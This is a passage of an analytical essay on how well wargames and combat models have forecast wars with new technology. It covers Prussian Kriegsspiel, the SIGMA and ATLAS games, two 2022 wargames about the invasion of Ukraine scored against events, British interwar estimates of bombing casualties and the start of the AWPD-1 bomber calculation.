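# How well wargames and simulations have predicted wars fought with new technology

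## What wargames and simulations are, and what they are asked to forecast

Armed forces mainly use wargames, combat models, exercises and weapon tests to judge what a weapon will do in a future war. Planners used these methods between the world wars for the bomber, the tank and the aircraft carrier, and use them today for drones and software that helps choose targets. Each method replaces some part of war with something cheaper and safer. A wargame has no troops, a combat model has no troops or commanders, an exercise has no live fire, and a weapon test has no enemy. When a forecast fails, the first place to look for the cause is usually the part of war that the method left out.

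### Four methods

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions for each side, and rules or judges determine the results. In a German wargame that caused a stir in early 2026, the scholar Alexander Gabuev played Vladimir Putin. According to Meduza's *He played Putin and broke NATO in three days* (2026), Gabuev's side accused Lithuania of blocking supplies to Kaliningrad, a Russian territory separated from the rest of Russia. It used drones to gain control by fire, mined the border between Lithuania and Poland without sending in soldiers, and only then moved troops in. Gabuev said the opposing players had not prepared for anything like this.

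*Adjudication* is the step in a wargame that decides what a move achieved. In the SIGMA games, which senior US officials played in 1964 to explore a war in Vietnam, a control group adjudicated. According to Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, the group ruled on the effect of the bombing, American opinion, and whether the attacks were affecting the Viet Cong and the government in Hanoi.

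Robert Rubel, a naval aviator who later headed the wargaming department of the US Naval War College, compared two styles of adjudication in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). In a "rigidly assessed" game, fixed rules, tables and dice determine the results. In a "freely assessed" game, umpires use their own judgement. They may have a result in mind before the move begins, because the sponsor needs the game to reach a certain point in the time available, and then work backwards to the losses that would have led there. Rubel gives a hypothetical example of two games in which ships of the same class are sunk. One was designed to study how the ship would fare near a hostile coast. In the other, umpires sank the ship only to give the staff damage reports to handle, so adding up the sinkings from both games would not show how vulnerable the ship is.

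A combat model is a set of equations or a computer program that calculates losses, movement or the winner. Analysts choose the inputs beforehand, and no human player makes decisions while it runs. In the early 1960s, analysts at SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe, ran a model called ATLAS on the German invasion of western Europe in May 1940 to see where it would place the front. Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian who built combat models, described this work in a 1990 talk, *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (published in 2017). Many people in the US Defense Department call such programs wargames, but Appleget, Kline and Burks object because a wargame exists to study human decisions.

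In an exercise, real units operate in the field or at sea without real fire. Their commanders make the decisions, and umpires or instruments determine the casualties. British infantry, for example, have attacked and defended positions using rifles that fire harmless laser pulses instead of bullets, while sensors on each soldier record the hits. A weapon test has no opponent. Engineers fire the rifle at a target on a proving ground, under conditions they choose, and measure the result.

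Rifle fire also shows how much results can differ between these settings. In the laser trials defensive fire almost always stopped the attack, whereas in real wars attacks often got through. David Rowland, a British operations analyst, therefore studied more than 100 small battles from the Boer War and the two world wars. By Dupuy's account, he found that troops under fire performed 7 to 10 times worse than the trials implied, and the trial results already included a loss of similar size between proving ground and field. If both factors hold, a rifleman in battle is roughly a fiftieth to a hundredth as effective as on the proving ground. Dupuy attributed the gap to fear, which no peacetime method can produce. These estimates are for riflemen, and a drone operator in a cellar some kilometres back may lose less of their skill, or lose it to jamming instead.

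The modern wargame comes from Prussia. Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, credits it to Baron von Reisswitz, an official in Breslau who in 1811 built a model of real terrain and used blocks for the units. Players gave their orders to an umpire, who moved the blocks, resolved the fighting and told each player only what a commander in that position would know. The umpire determined losses by rolling dice and consulting tables that allowed for range and terrain. In 1824 Reisswitz's son, a lieutenant, adapted the game to ordinary topographical maps, which made it cheaper and easier to carry. General von Müffling, the chief of staff, was bored when the demonstration began, but by the end he exclaimed that this was "training for war", and he soon ordered every garrison to play. The Prussians used *Kriegsspiel*, as they called it, for instruction, but its tables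 already contained forecasts of what a given fire would do at a given range. In the 1870s German officers began to replace many of the rules with the judgement of combat veterans, which made play much faster. This worked while the veterans of 1871 were still serving, but their successors had no combat experience on which to base their judgements.

The boundaries between the methods are loose. Caffrey counts the US Air Force's Red Flag exercise as a wargame because the aircrews face a thinking opponent, while Rubel uses a definition that excludes real forces. Schneider has a strict academic definition, which requires human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario, and found that it did not fit many of the old games in Hoover's archive. When judging a forecast, it matters more who made the decisions and who ruled on the results than what the method is called.

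### Two meanings of calibration

Calibration usually means adjusting a model's numbers until its results match data, which does not add anything the model's builders left out. Major W. R. Livermore of the US Army's engineers calibrated a wargame in 1883. He translated the German rules, compared their loss tables with figures from the American Civil War and from Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870–71, and found, Caffrey reports, that the tables usually understated losses. He corrected them. General Sherman, who then headed the army, still rejected the game, objecting that it treated men as blocks of wood, without fear or leadership. He had a point, and correcting the tables could not address it, because units in Livermore's game fought to the last man.

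In forecasting research, a forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70 percent chance happen about seven times in ten. Checking this takes many forecasts, and each forecast about a war can be compared with only one outcome. Most wargames do not produce a percentage because, as Rubel notes, most are played only once. Analysts can run a computer model a thousand times and report that Blue, the sponsor's own side, won 800 of the runs against Red, the enemy. But that 80 percent is the chance of winning the real war only if the model's rules are right, so a model that closely fits past battles can still give badly calibrated forecasts.

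Prediction, which commits to an answer beforehand, can also be confused with retrodiction, which "predicts" a battle whose result is already known. Retrodiction is the only test available in peacetime, but it is easy to abuse, as analysts using the ATLAS model showed. Their first run of the 1940 campaign put the Allies on the Rhine, although the real Allied armies had collapsed that May. After they adjusted the model, the Allies reached Berlin. The analysts said they were satisfied with ATLAS and concluded that the 1940 campaign was worthless as a test because weapons had changed so much in twenty years. Dupuy, who recounted the episode as a criticism, blamed the model's inability to represent German strategy or the difference in fighting quality between the two sides.

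The remedy is validation, which means testing a model on battles that its builders did not use to set its numbers. Dupuy suggested as a rule of thumb that a model should get success or failure right about four times in five, and that its average losses and average rate of advance over five battles should each come within a factor of about 1.5 of the historical averages. He accepted that a war with different weapons cannot be predicted from history, but thought it "relatively easy" to allow for new weapons by comparing their characteristics with those of old ones. This is doubtful, because before a new weapon's first battle its characteristics come from tests and trials, and Dupuy himself, citing Rowland, had just explained that these are badly misleading.

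### Five estimates

A forecast of war with a new weapon rests on five estimates, whether or not the forecaster writes them down:

1. What the weapon does each time somebody uses it.
2. What losses follow when both sides use their weapons in numbers, for days or months.
3. What each side chooses to do.
4. How fast both sides adapt, with new tactics, countermeasures or copies of the weapon.
5. How the war ends, when, and on whose terms.

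An error in the first causes an error in the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planners want a 90 percent chance of destroying each target, and that tests give their missile a kill probability (the chance that one shot destroys its target) of 0.5. If the shots are independent, four per target are enough, because the chance that all four miss is 0.5 to the fourth power, about 6 percent. If the kill probability in battle turns out to be 0.1, they need 22 per target. A stock of 400 missiles is then enough for 18 targets instead of 100, and the planners' assumptions about the following week are wrong too.

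Wargame rules can also leave out a new weapon entirely. In 1936 the rules for the US Naval War College's games had no entry for Japan's new Long Lance torpedo, which could reach 20,000 metres, because American intelligence did not know of it. As Curry observes in *Professional Wargaming* (2020), rule writers cannot include a weapon they have never heard of.

Tests inform the first estimate, models and exercises the second, and wargames the third. No method is dedicated to the fourth, which concerns adaptation. Studying adaptation takes repeated rounds, and Schneider says that most Defense Department games are one-offs or happen once a year. Rubel is fairly comfortable predicting physical effects in a battle, since a general whose main supply route is cut will probably withdraw. He is much more doubtful about predicting effects on populations and national leaders, and the fifth estimate depends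 on those.

### Should a game predict at all?

Many people who design wargames deny that they are forecasting anything. Peter Perla, a long-time analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses who wrote a standard book on wargaming, told Dupuy so in the early 1990s. *Perla On Dupuy* (Woodford, 2018) reprints his recollection of the conversation. "We can't even predict the outcome of a Super Bowl game," Perla said, let alone a battle. Dupuy seemed taken aback and asked, "What are we doing? What's the point?" Perla gave what he later called his stock answers, that games develop insights, identify issues and raise questions. In 2017 he thought he had been "pretty dogmatic in those days".

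In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), Perla and McGrady argue that a game affects its players much as real experience does, because they make decisions and live with the consequences. This leaves them better prepared, even for a crisis that differs in detail from the one they played. They admit the record is uneven. The US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s helped train the commanders who won in the Pacific, while a game that the US disaster agency held in 2004 did not seem to help it much when Hurricane Katrina struck.

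Rubel argues that a game "can never be truly predictive" because war turns on thousands of accidents outside any commander's control. Players also take risks they would avoid with real lives at stake, and in the Cold War games Blue often lost amphibious groups that its players had left exposed. Luck also affects results. In one teaching game at the Naval War College, a small Red force crippled a larger fleet after a run of rolls that Rubel puts at roughly three chances in ten thousand, and a student complained that he was playing "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Yet Rubel calls the predictive value of what players learn "critical". He reconciles these claims by saying that a game indicates which causes may lead to which effects, and that this knowledge helps a commander choose.

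That concedes more to Dupuy than it seems to, because "If we do this, that will probably follow" is a conditional forecast, which anyone can check once the condition is met. Dupuy demanded that a model reproduce past battles before anyone trusted it with future ones. The Dupuy Institute, which carries on his work, has pointed to the public casualty estimates that he and the institute made for the 1991 Gulf War, Bosnia and the Iraqi insurgency. The disagreement is over which of the five estimates a method can support. Dupuy spoke mostly of losses and advance rates, which can be checked against hundreds of past battles, while Perla and Rubel had in mind commanders' choices, for which there is much less data.

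"Wargames do not predict what will happen in conflict or crisis," Schneider said in PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023); they show how and why an outcome came about. Yet she says that the SIGMA games, which pointed to a long, expensive war and to the failure of gradual escalation, "predicted the future" and that the officials who played them ignored the result. The players escalated step by step, much as the government later did, but the control group made the predictions about how little the bombing would achieve and how the public would react.

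In November 2026 she returned to the question with Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military, in the podcast *Can War Games Predict Wars?* (2026). They discussed, among other things, how often a game's result agrees with its sponsor's prior opinion and how easily political will gets left out. Rubel saw both happen in the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000. The scenario rewarded fast decisions, and the game's directors pressed the small group playing the national leadership to be quick and aggressive. Blue struck first and won an overwhelming victory, and the report praised fast, networked command. Rubel thought the finding invalid because the game's political leadership had been so unrealistic.

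Planners use the results of wargames and simulations as forecasts, whatever the designers say. A US Army handbook of the late 1990s, quoted by a reader in answer to Dupuy's talk, called it "a mistake, repeat mistake" to validate war plans with training simulations, which suggests that some planners did so. Senior officials often rely on lessons from games they once played, Schneider says, and organisations have changed rules to influence outcomes and leaked the results that suited them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US Third Army planners produced explicit forecasts, and Anderson finds in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* that they greatly overestimated both the casualties and the length of the war.

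Critics of the German game of 2026 also treated it as a forecast. In Euromaidan Press' *Enter the “gray zone”* (2026), Lithuania's armed forces say they would respond without waiting for decisions in other countries, and Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* complains that such games seem to assume NATO has no early warning. In *I Was the Russian Commander in a War Game* (Foreign Policy, May 2026), a player draws on that experience to warn that Europe will enter its most dangerous period once the fighting in Ukraine stops.

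Planners sometimes mistake a wargame's assumptions for its forecasts. In 1905 the British General Staff ran a wargame about sending an army to Belgium. The scenario assumed that Germany would invade Belgium only several months into a war with France, and with only about seven corps, which kept the attack south of the river Meuse. Halstead, in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, shows that no move in the game tested these assumptions. British strategists nevertheless came to believe that they would have time and space to spare, and the belief took years to dispel.

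## How to score a forecast of a war: two games about Ukraine in 2022

In February 2022, Marine Corps University in Virginia held a four-day wargame about a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The real invasion began less than two weeks later, and by 2 March the game's organiser and two of its players had published a comparison of the game with the war so far. That spring they played a second game, about the rest of the year. Few wargames are this easy to check against events, and the two published accounts also show how a game's record can come to look better than it was.

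### Four steps

The first step is to find a claim recorded before the event. A player's memory of what the group discussed is not enough, because nobody can now tell how seriously the group took each idea.

Next, the scorer splits the claim into parts that can each turn out true or false. "Kyiv will fall within 72 hours" can be checked because it names a place and a deadline, unlike the vaguer "Russia will win quickly." It helps to decide beforehand whose map or casualty count to use.

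Each part then needs a measure. For a yes-or-no claim, a hit or a miss will do. For a quantity such as deaths, the factor error works better, where F is the forecast and O the outcome:

factor error = the larger of F/O and O/F

A forecast of 10,000 deaths has a factor error of 2 whether 5,000 or 20,000 people die. For a stated chance, forecasters use the Brier score, which takes its name from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier:

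Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the chance the forecaster gave to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An analyst who gave Kyiv a 90 percent chance of falling within three days would score 0.81 on that question, and one who said 30 percent would score 0.09.

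The last step is to compare the forecast with a rival that took little effort, such as "the front will stay where it is" or whatever most experts expected at the time. With Brier scores the comparison is:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ rival's score)

In the example, a score of 0.09 against the rival's 0.81 gives a skill of 0.89. A skill of zero means the forecast did no better than the rival, and a negative skill means it did worse. Without this comparison, a game that got seven out of ten things right looks impressive even if any newspaper reader would have got the same seven right.

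### What the experts expected

The rival forecast for February 2022 is unusually well documented. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Cohen and O'Brien (2024) collected 181 pieces of research and commentary, mostly from think tanks and major media. Between 10 and 20 analysts dominated the discussion, and they largely agreed that Russia could surround or seize Kyiv in days and beat Ukraine's army in weeks. One told the *New York Times* that Russia could devastate the Ukrainian forces in the east within 30 to 40 minutes. CSIS itself had published a warning in November 2021 that Russian units would probably overrun Kyiv in hours. Most dissenters were outside this group, and they included retired officers who had helped train Ukraine's army.

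The most precise version came from General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US officer. According to Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*, he told lawmakers in closed briefings on 2 and 3 February that the city could fall in that time, with 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers killed. Kyiv never fell, so the first claim is a miss. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* put the Russian dead at up to 450,000 by mid-2026, a factor error of more than 110. But scoring the deaths this way counts the same mistake twice, since Milley's estimate was for a campaign of days or weeks. The ratio of deaths is a fairer test. He expected nearly four Ukrainian soldiers to die for each Russian, and by CSIS's estimates many more Russians than Ukrainians have died.

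Strictly, no outcome can prove wrong a claim that a city "could" fall. Three months later Senator Angus King told the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency that senators had been told explicitly that Kyiv "would fall in 3 days". Officials may have used different words in different briefings, or King may have remembered the warning as firmer than it was, since people can exaggerate failed forecasts as well as successful ones when they retell them.

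Some analysts have defended the experts. CNAS (2022), another Washington think tank, reported a discussion among specialists on the Russian military who thought the invasion plan made no sense and broke with Russia's own doctrine, exercises and past operations. On this view, the experts judged the army correctly, but it then fought in a way nobody would have advised. Cohen and O'Brien answer that the experts left out too much. The experts rarely mentioned corruption in the Russian army, though they often mentioned it in Ukraine, and major think tanks published fewer than five reports on a possible war from the Ukrainian side. In his foreword to the study, the historian Hew Strachan adds that Britain treated its trainers' reports on Ukrainian units as a matter of defence relations and did not use them to judge how well Ukraine would fight.

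Russia's bad plan can explain its failed first week, but it explains much less about the years after Russia dropped the plan. However, Cohen and O'Brien chose their quotations knowing how the war had gone, and O'Brien had already criticised the analysts in *The Atlantic* in the war's early weeks, so their study is also one side's account of an argument.

### The first game

*The Wargame Before the War* (Lacey, Barrick and Barrick, 2022) compared a wargame with the real war as the war entered its fifth day. One of the three had run the game, and the other two had played Russia and Ukraine. They thought it had matched the Russian moves with "uncanny accuracy", but the eight claims below, taken from their own description, give a more mixed result.

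| In the game | In the war | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Russia attacked from Belarus, the north-east, Donetsk and Crimea | It did | Hit |
| A Russian tank army passed north of Kharkiv, heading for the bend of the Dnieper | It took that direction | Hit |
| The advance from Crimea went fastest | It did | Hit |
| Russia used only a fraction of its firepower | It did, in the first days | Hit |
| Russia bombarded for days before its main ground attack | The two began together | Miss |
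| Ukraine's air force had virtually ceased to exist by day three, at a cost of 30 to 40 Russian aircraft | It kept flying | Miss |
| Ukraine pulled most of its Donbas troops back to the Dnieper | Most of them stayed and fought there | Miss |
| Three Ukrainian brigades left Kharkiv to counterattack, and Ukraine lost one | Ukraine held on to the city and defended it | Miss |

The score of four out of eight depends on how the list is divided into rows. Counting each of the four directions in the first row separately would change it to seven out of eleven without adding any information about the game.

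The game deserves little credit for predicting the lines of advance. A rival forecast was public two weeks before the invasion, when NBC News reported on 10 February that US intelligence saw nine probable Russian routes into Ukraine. The Russian armies were also already at the border, which left few directions to choose from.

The game deserves more credit for predicting Russia's restraint. Most experts had expected a devastating opening bombardment. The Russian player held back in the hope of a quick surrender, and spared Ukraine's four regional headquarters so that they could pass on the order to stop fighting. The game was also more accurate than the 72-hour forecast. When play stopped, the defences north of Kyiv had not broken and, the players thought, might have held for a considerable time with support.

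The game was least accurate about the air war. In the game, Russian missiles, aircraft and special forces knocked out the core of Ukraine's air defences in two days, although some mobile launchers survived. Russia then destroyed most of the Ukrainian air force on the ground and supported its own troops from the air unopposed. In the real war, Ukraine was still flying more than 30 sorties a day as the fifth day began. Lacey and colleagues explained that in the first 24 hours the real Russians had fired about as many missiles and bombs as the Russian side in the game, but had spread them over many kinds of target instead of concentrating on air defences.

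Eight months later this explanation looked doubtful. For *Russian Air War In Ukraine*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Bronk, Reynolds and Watling (2022) interviewed Ukrainian air force and intelligence officers. They found that Russian aircraft had flown about 140 sorties a day at the start of the war. For the first three days the aircraft had aimed mainly at air defences, attacking more than 100 radars, bases, depots and missile positions. Bronk admitted that he had been wrong to conclude in his early analysis that there was little Russian air activity.

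The Russians aimed at roughly the same targets as the players, at least from the air, but the strikes did not work. They mostly hit fixed radars and outdated launchers, while the mobile launchers moved. Single aircraft flew most of the strikes, and the Russians were poor at checking the damage, so they seldom hit a target again. Russian jamming blinded many Ukrainian radars at first, but it also disrupted the Russian army's radios, and after two days the Russians cut it back. By early March their aircraft could enter Ukrainian-held airspace only at very low altitude, where shoulder-fired missiles soon made losses too high.

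The RUSI findings also cast some doubt on the game's success in predicting Russian restraint. Russia had assembled about 350 modern combat aircraft, so 140 sorties a day is less than one flight per aircraft every two days. Russia may have partly chosen to hold back, as in the game, but Bronk and colleagues also thought its air force lacked the capacity to run large, complex operations. If so, the player correctly predicted what Russia would do but was only partly right about the reasons.

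Rubel trusted games more on physical effects than on leaders' decisions, but this game was more accurate about a leader's decision. A player anticipated an odd choice by the Kremlin that most specialists had missed, while the adjudication badly overestimated what missiles and aircraft would do to mobile air defences. One game is not enough to overturn Rubel's view, but it is a reason to check assumptions about weapons as carefully as assumptions about people.

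### Why the record flatters games

Most wargames on real war plans are secret, and the ones that become public are not a fair sample. Suppose 20 military staffs each play out an invasion, and each has a one in ten chance of matching the first week by luck. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Only the staffs that match have a good reason to publish. Secrecy also distorts the record of failed forecasts. Milley's, for example, became public only because lawmakers described it to journalists.

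The players of the first game published quickly and were open about the air war, but their account tends to present the game's results as hits. They noted two differences between the Russian advances in the game and in the war, and added that they had discussed both during play. Players discuss many possibilities over four days, so discussing one doesn't amount to predicting it. The players also wrote that nobody involved had been "much surprised by anything unfolding on the ground", which describes how they felt once the war had begun. At Kharkiv, the Ukrainian player sent brigades out to fight, and the post-game review concluded that they should have stayed in the city. The account presents Ukraine's real defence of Kharkiv as agreeing with the review, which makes a miss look more like a hit.

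Because the authors were writing on the fifth day, they also had to score the game on incomplete news. According to reports, Ukrainian units were taking heavy losses as they left the Donbas line. The authors counted this as a correct prediction, though most of the Ukrainian army there went on defending its positions. They also expected the Russian army to learn from its early failures and renew its advance, but it withdrew from the north entirely in early April.

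An easy remedy is for the organisers to record the moves, maps and losses on the last day of play and deposit a dated copy with someone outside the game. They would then publish the record regardless of what happened.

### The second game

As the war entered its second month, the same organisers reopened the game with turns of three months instead of one day, to play a full year. West Point's Modern War Institute published their account on 4 April 2022. They had planned to study resistance in an occupied Ukraine, because they assumed that Russia would wear down the Ukrainian army and take the whole country within about four months. During play they found that Russia was too weak to do this. The players expected a stalemate for the next twelve months, which they compared to 1915. They expected Ukraine to grow stronger but to remain unable to retake its territory.

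The game did well at forecasting what Russia could not do. Russia did not take Kyiv, Kharkiv or Odesa. In the game, Russian losses over a year approached the size of the force gathered around Ukraine beforehand, which one press estimate of December 2021 put at 175,000. In November 2022, Milley said that well over 100,000 Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded (Fortune, 2022). At that rate the first year's total would be at least 140,000, so the game's factor error is roughly 1.2 or better. That is within the 1.5 that Dupuy suggested as a standard for combat models, and far smaller than the error in Milley's own February estimate.

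Most of the moves in the game did not match the war. The Putin player overruled generals who wanted to concentrate on the east, and in December Russia was still trying to isolate Kyiv while using its last reserves to attack towards Odesa. The real Kremlin had announced a shift to the east a few days before the account of the game appeared. In the winter turn, Ukraine gave up much of the Donbas to shorten its front, which it did not do in reality.

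The forecast that Ukraine could not retake ground proved wrong within the year it covered. In September 2022 Ukraine attacked in the Kharkiv region and recaptured the supply hubs of Kupiansk and Izium, according to the conflict monitor ACLED. Ukrinform's *Ukraine's defense forces recaptured 40% of territory after Feb 24* quotes a Ukrainian general's estimate that Ukraine regained 12,000 square kilometres and about 500 settlements in the region that autumn. In the south, Russia completed its withdrawal from the west bank of the Dnieper on 11 November, according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 13* (2022) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington group that maps the front.

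Two estimates of how much territory Ukraine regained differ by a factor of nearly 1.9. The Ukrainian general gave almost 40,000 square kilometres, or 40 percent of what Russia had occupied since February. ISW's figure, reported in bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine liberates 74,000 square kilometres since Russia’s invasion* (2022), was around 75,000, or 63 percent. Part of the gap may be land that Russian columns crossed but never really held. A forecast of territory therefore cannot be scored precisely, but this one was a miss by either count.

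After that autumn the war became what the players had described. Ukraine's 2023 offensive, for which planners also ran games, did not restore movement. Russia took about 3,604 square kilometres in 2024 and 4,831 in 2025, according to CSIS figures reprinted in Small Wars Journal (2026). Together, those gains equal 1.4 percent of Ukraine and about a fifth of the lower estimate of what Ukraine regained in 2022. CSIS (2025) found that Russia advanced 50 metres a day in areas such as Kharkiv, slower than the Allies on the Somme in 1916. In October 2026 Russia lost more ground than it took for the second month running, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026).

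The game forecast a stalemate over twelve months, but those months contained the largest Ukrainian gains of the war. The stalemate that came later is weak evidence for the game, because a forecast of stalemate with no end date would come true sooner or later in almost any long war. Simply predicting that the front would stay where it was would have made the same mistake in 2022 and done equally well afterwards, so the game had almost no skill on this question. The account of the game also suggested that it might be time to discuss an outright Ukrainian victory, and it did not rule out a sudden Ukrainian collapse, so a sympathetic reader could find support in it for almost any result.

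### Fifty drones

The second game included an explicit forecast about a new weapon. Open sources credited Ukraine with more than fifty armed drones on near-constant patrol. The organisers assumed that one in ten would destroy a vehicle each day:

50 drones × 0.1 vehicles a day × 30 days = 150 vehicles a month

Over the nine months to Christmas this comes to 1,350 vehicles. The organisers thought that ten percent was probably far too low.

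The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that Ukraine keeps fifty drones flying for nine months and that Russia never gets better at shooting them down. Russian air defences were already improving by then. Bronk and colleagues found them poorly coordinated in the first week and highly effective from March onwards. If Russia shot down 3 percent of the remaining drones each day (an invented figure) and Ukraine could not replace them, the drones would destroy about 5 ÷ 0.03, or 167, vehicles before none were left, an eighth of the forecast.

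Recorded losses allow only a rough check. Defence Blog's *CSIS* summarises a count of more than 1,800 Russian tanks and 3,000 infantry fighting vehicles lost between January 2024 and mid-2025, or about 280 a month from all causes. The game's fifty drones would have destroyed 150 vehicles a month, more than half that rate, in 2022, when both sides had far fewer drones. That looks high for so small a fleet, but the count leaves out other kinds of vehicle, and calculating a proper factor error would require a figure for drone kills alone.

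### Forecasts that nobody can score

In 2014 and 2015 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US military, ran a series of wargames about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. Cohen and O'Brien write that in the games Russia attacked with about 27 battalions, while NATO had a week's warning and could bring in 12, most of them lighter. The Russians reached the Baltic capitals in 36 to 60 hours, according to The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024).

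That forecast is precise, but it can't be scored because Russia has not attacked the Baltic states. NATO has since stationed multinational battalions there, so an invasion now would not match the conditions in the games. If the games helped persuade governments to send those troops, they may have been useful in a way that made their forecast impossible to check. The war in Ukraine is relevant to one of the games' assumptions, because Russian battalions there fought much worse than Western analysts had expected. But Ukraine had a much larger army than Estonia has and far more room to retreat, so Russia's failure at Kyiv does not show that RAND's 60-hour estimate was wrong.

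A forecaster can make scoring easy by stating a probability and saying in advance what would change it. On 5 December 2026, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) gave an 80 to 95 percent chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength. The newsletter's previous issue had listed four developments that would lower the estimate, and none had occurred. The newsletter also keeps a scorecard, which that week recorded a failed judgement from October. If the new forecast is right, its Brier score will be between 0.0025 and 0.04, and if it is wrong, between 0.64 and 0.90.

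Anyone scoring a forecast this way must still choose whose map to use. The newsletter reported a net Russian loss of territory in each of its last six reporting periods, which together covered all of November. But Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, cite ISW's figure for the same month, a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres.

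## Estimating what a single new weapon will do: bombers and guided missiles

The first of the five estimates, what a weapon does each time it is used, is harder than it looks, even though engineers can test the weapon before a war starts. Planners take an effect per use, such as casualties per ton of bombs or a missile's kill probability, and multiply it by the number of uses they expect. Errors usually come from the effect per use, which is based on tests or a few early uses in war. It depends on who the crews were, what they aimed at, and how well prepared the people under attack were.

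### Fifty casualties per ton

Between the world wars the British government prepared for air raids that it expected to kill hundreds of thousands of people. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's 1950 official history of Britain's wartime social services, traces the origin of this forecast. In the First World War German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton, including 1,413 deaths. In London, the 16 night raids by aeroplanes in 1917 and 1918 caused 52 casualties per ton, and the two day raids caused 121. In 1924 the Air Staff, the senior planners of the Royal Air Force, thought it "fair to assume" 50 casualties per ton in a crowded city, a third of them fatal.

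Eighteen raids are a small sample, so one deadly raid can dominate it. According to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), on the British government's history blog, German bombers killed 836 people in 52 raids over Britain in the year from May 1917. One raid on London on 13 June killed 162 of them, nearly a fifth. The gap between the rates of 52 and 121 also shows how much the time of day mattered, since people were out in the streets during the day raids.

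British estimates of the bomb tonnage an enemy could drop kept growing. The Germans had dropped three tons on London in their worst raid of the First World War. In 1922 Lord Balfour, who chaired the Committee of Imperial Defence, wrote of 75 tons a day. The Air Staff's figure was 150 tons by 1934 and 644 by 1937. The Air Staff reached 644 by assuming that Germany had 1,710 bombers that could carry 2,250 tons a day, subtracting a third for the bombers that would attack France, and making further deductions for defences, weather and accidents. It added that Germany might manage 3,500 tons on the first day, which included an allowance for the Germans' love of the "Kolossal".

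In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed 60 days of bombing and arrived at 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured. Those totals imply about 600 tons a day:

600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1,800,000 casualties, of which a third, 600,000, are deaths

Most senior civil servants kept using the rate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs after they no longer knew where it came from, Titmuss found in his chapter *The Expected Consequences*. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office expected to bury people in mass graves, because coffins would have taken 20 million square feet of timber a month. When the government's air raid department revised the rate, it raised it to 72, again based on a handful of raids on one crowded city. It relied on reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona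 in March 1938.

About 60,000 civilians died from bombing in Britain in the whole war. That makes the forecast look ten times too high, but the two totals cover very different periods. The figures in *Arithmetic of Stress*, where Titmuss compared the forecasts with the outcome, make it possible to separate the errors:

| | Forecast | Outcome | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 | 15 to 20, in night raids | 2.5 to 3.3 |
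| Tons a day on Britain in the heavy raids | about 600 | at most about 210 | about 3 |

The figure of 210 tons a day is an upper limit, because it assigns all of the roughly 57,000 tons Germany dropped on Britain up to the end of 1941 to the nine months of heavy bombing that began in September 1940. The planners' estimates of daily tonnage and of casualties per ton were each about three times too high, which made their estimate of daily casualties about nine times too high. Over the whole war Germany dropped about 71,000 tons, nearly twice what the planners had expected in 60 days, but much of it fell outside the big cities, and Britain as a whole suffered only about four casualties per ton. If the planners had known the full tonnage and kept their estimate of casualties per ton, they would have forecast 1.2 million deaths, which is 20 times too high instead of ten.

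Part of the error in the forecast casualty rate came from how people behaved. In London in early 1941, a ton of bombs caused about 20 casualties where more than forty people lived on each acre, and fewer than three where under five did. The government had organised evacuation and shelters because it feared the bomber, and these spread people out, so the forecast helped to make itself wrong. That is a fair defence of the planners, as is their duty to consider the worst case. Titmuss accepted both points but thought the gap too wide for them to explain. He also blamed uncritical use of the old figures and a lack of research, since the government had been unwilling to pay for studies of what high explosive does to a city and had barely done any.

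But the planners underestimated the damage a ton of bombs would do to houses. In the London raids of autumn 1940, each ton made about 80 people homeless for a time and another 35 for good, while killing four or five. About 2.25 million people lost their homes, at least temporarily, before the summer of 1941, which surprised the authorities. They had ordered a million burial forms but made little provision for survivors with nowhere to sleep.

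In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood used newer data on bombs to forecast what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. The Germans attacked the city that November, and a 1947 government book reported that a survey after the raid had "exactly confirmed" the forecast. Titmuss pointed out that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half as many bombs as the scientists had assumed. If the damage did match the forecast, each bomb did about twice as much damage as predicted, which offset the error in the number of bombs.

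### Aiming at German factories

In the summer of 1941 American air planners had to work out how many bombers it would take to cripple German industry. Their plan, known as AWPD-1, is a rare case in which every step of the calculation survives. *Victory Plan (Part B)* reproduces it:

1. They started with practice bombing from 20,000 feet. Half the bombs fell within 220 feet of the target in the direction of flight, and half within 275 feet to the side.
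2. For a target 100 feet square, the chance of a hit was 0.123 in one direction and 0.0966 in the other. Multiplied together, these give 0.012 per bomb.
3. They counted one bomb per aircraft and concluded that 220 bombers would give a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. (The formula gives about 190. With 220 the chance is 93 percent.)
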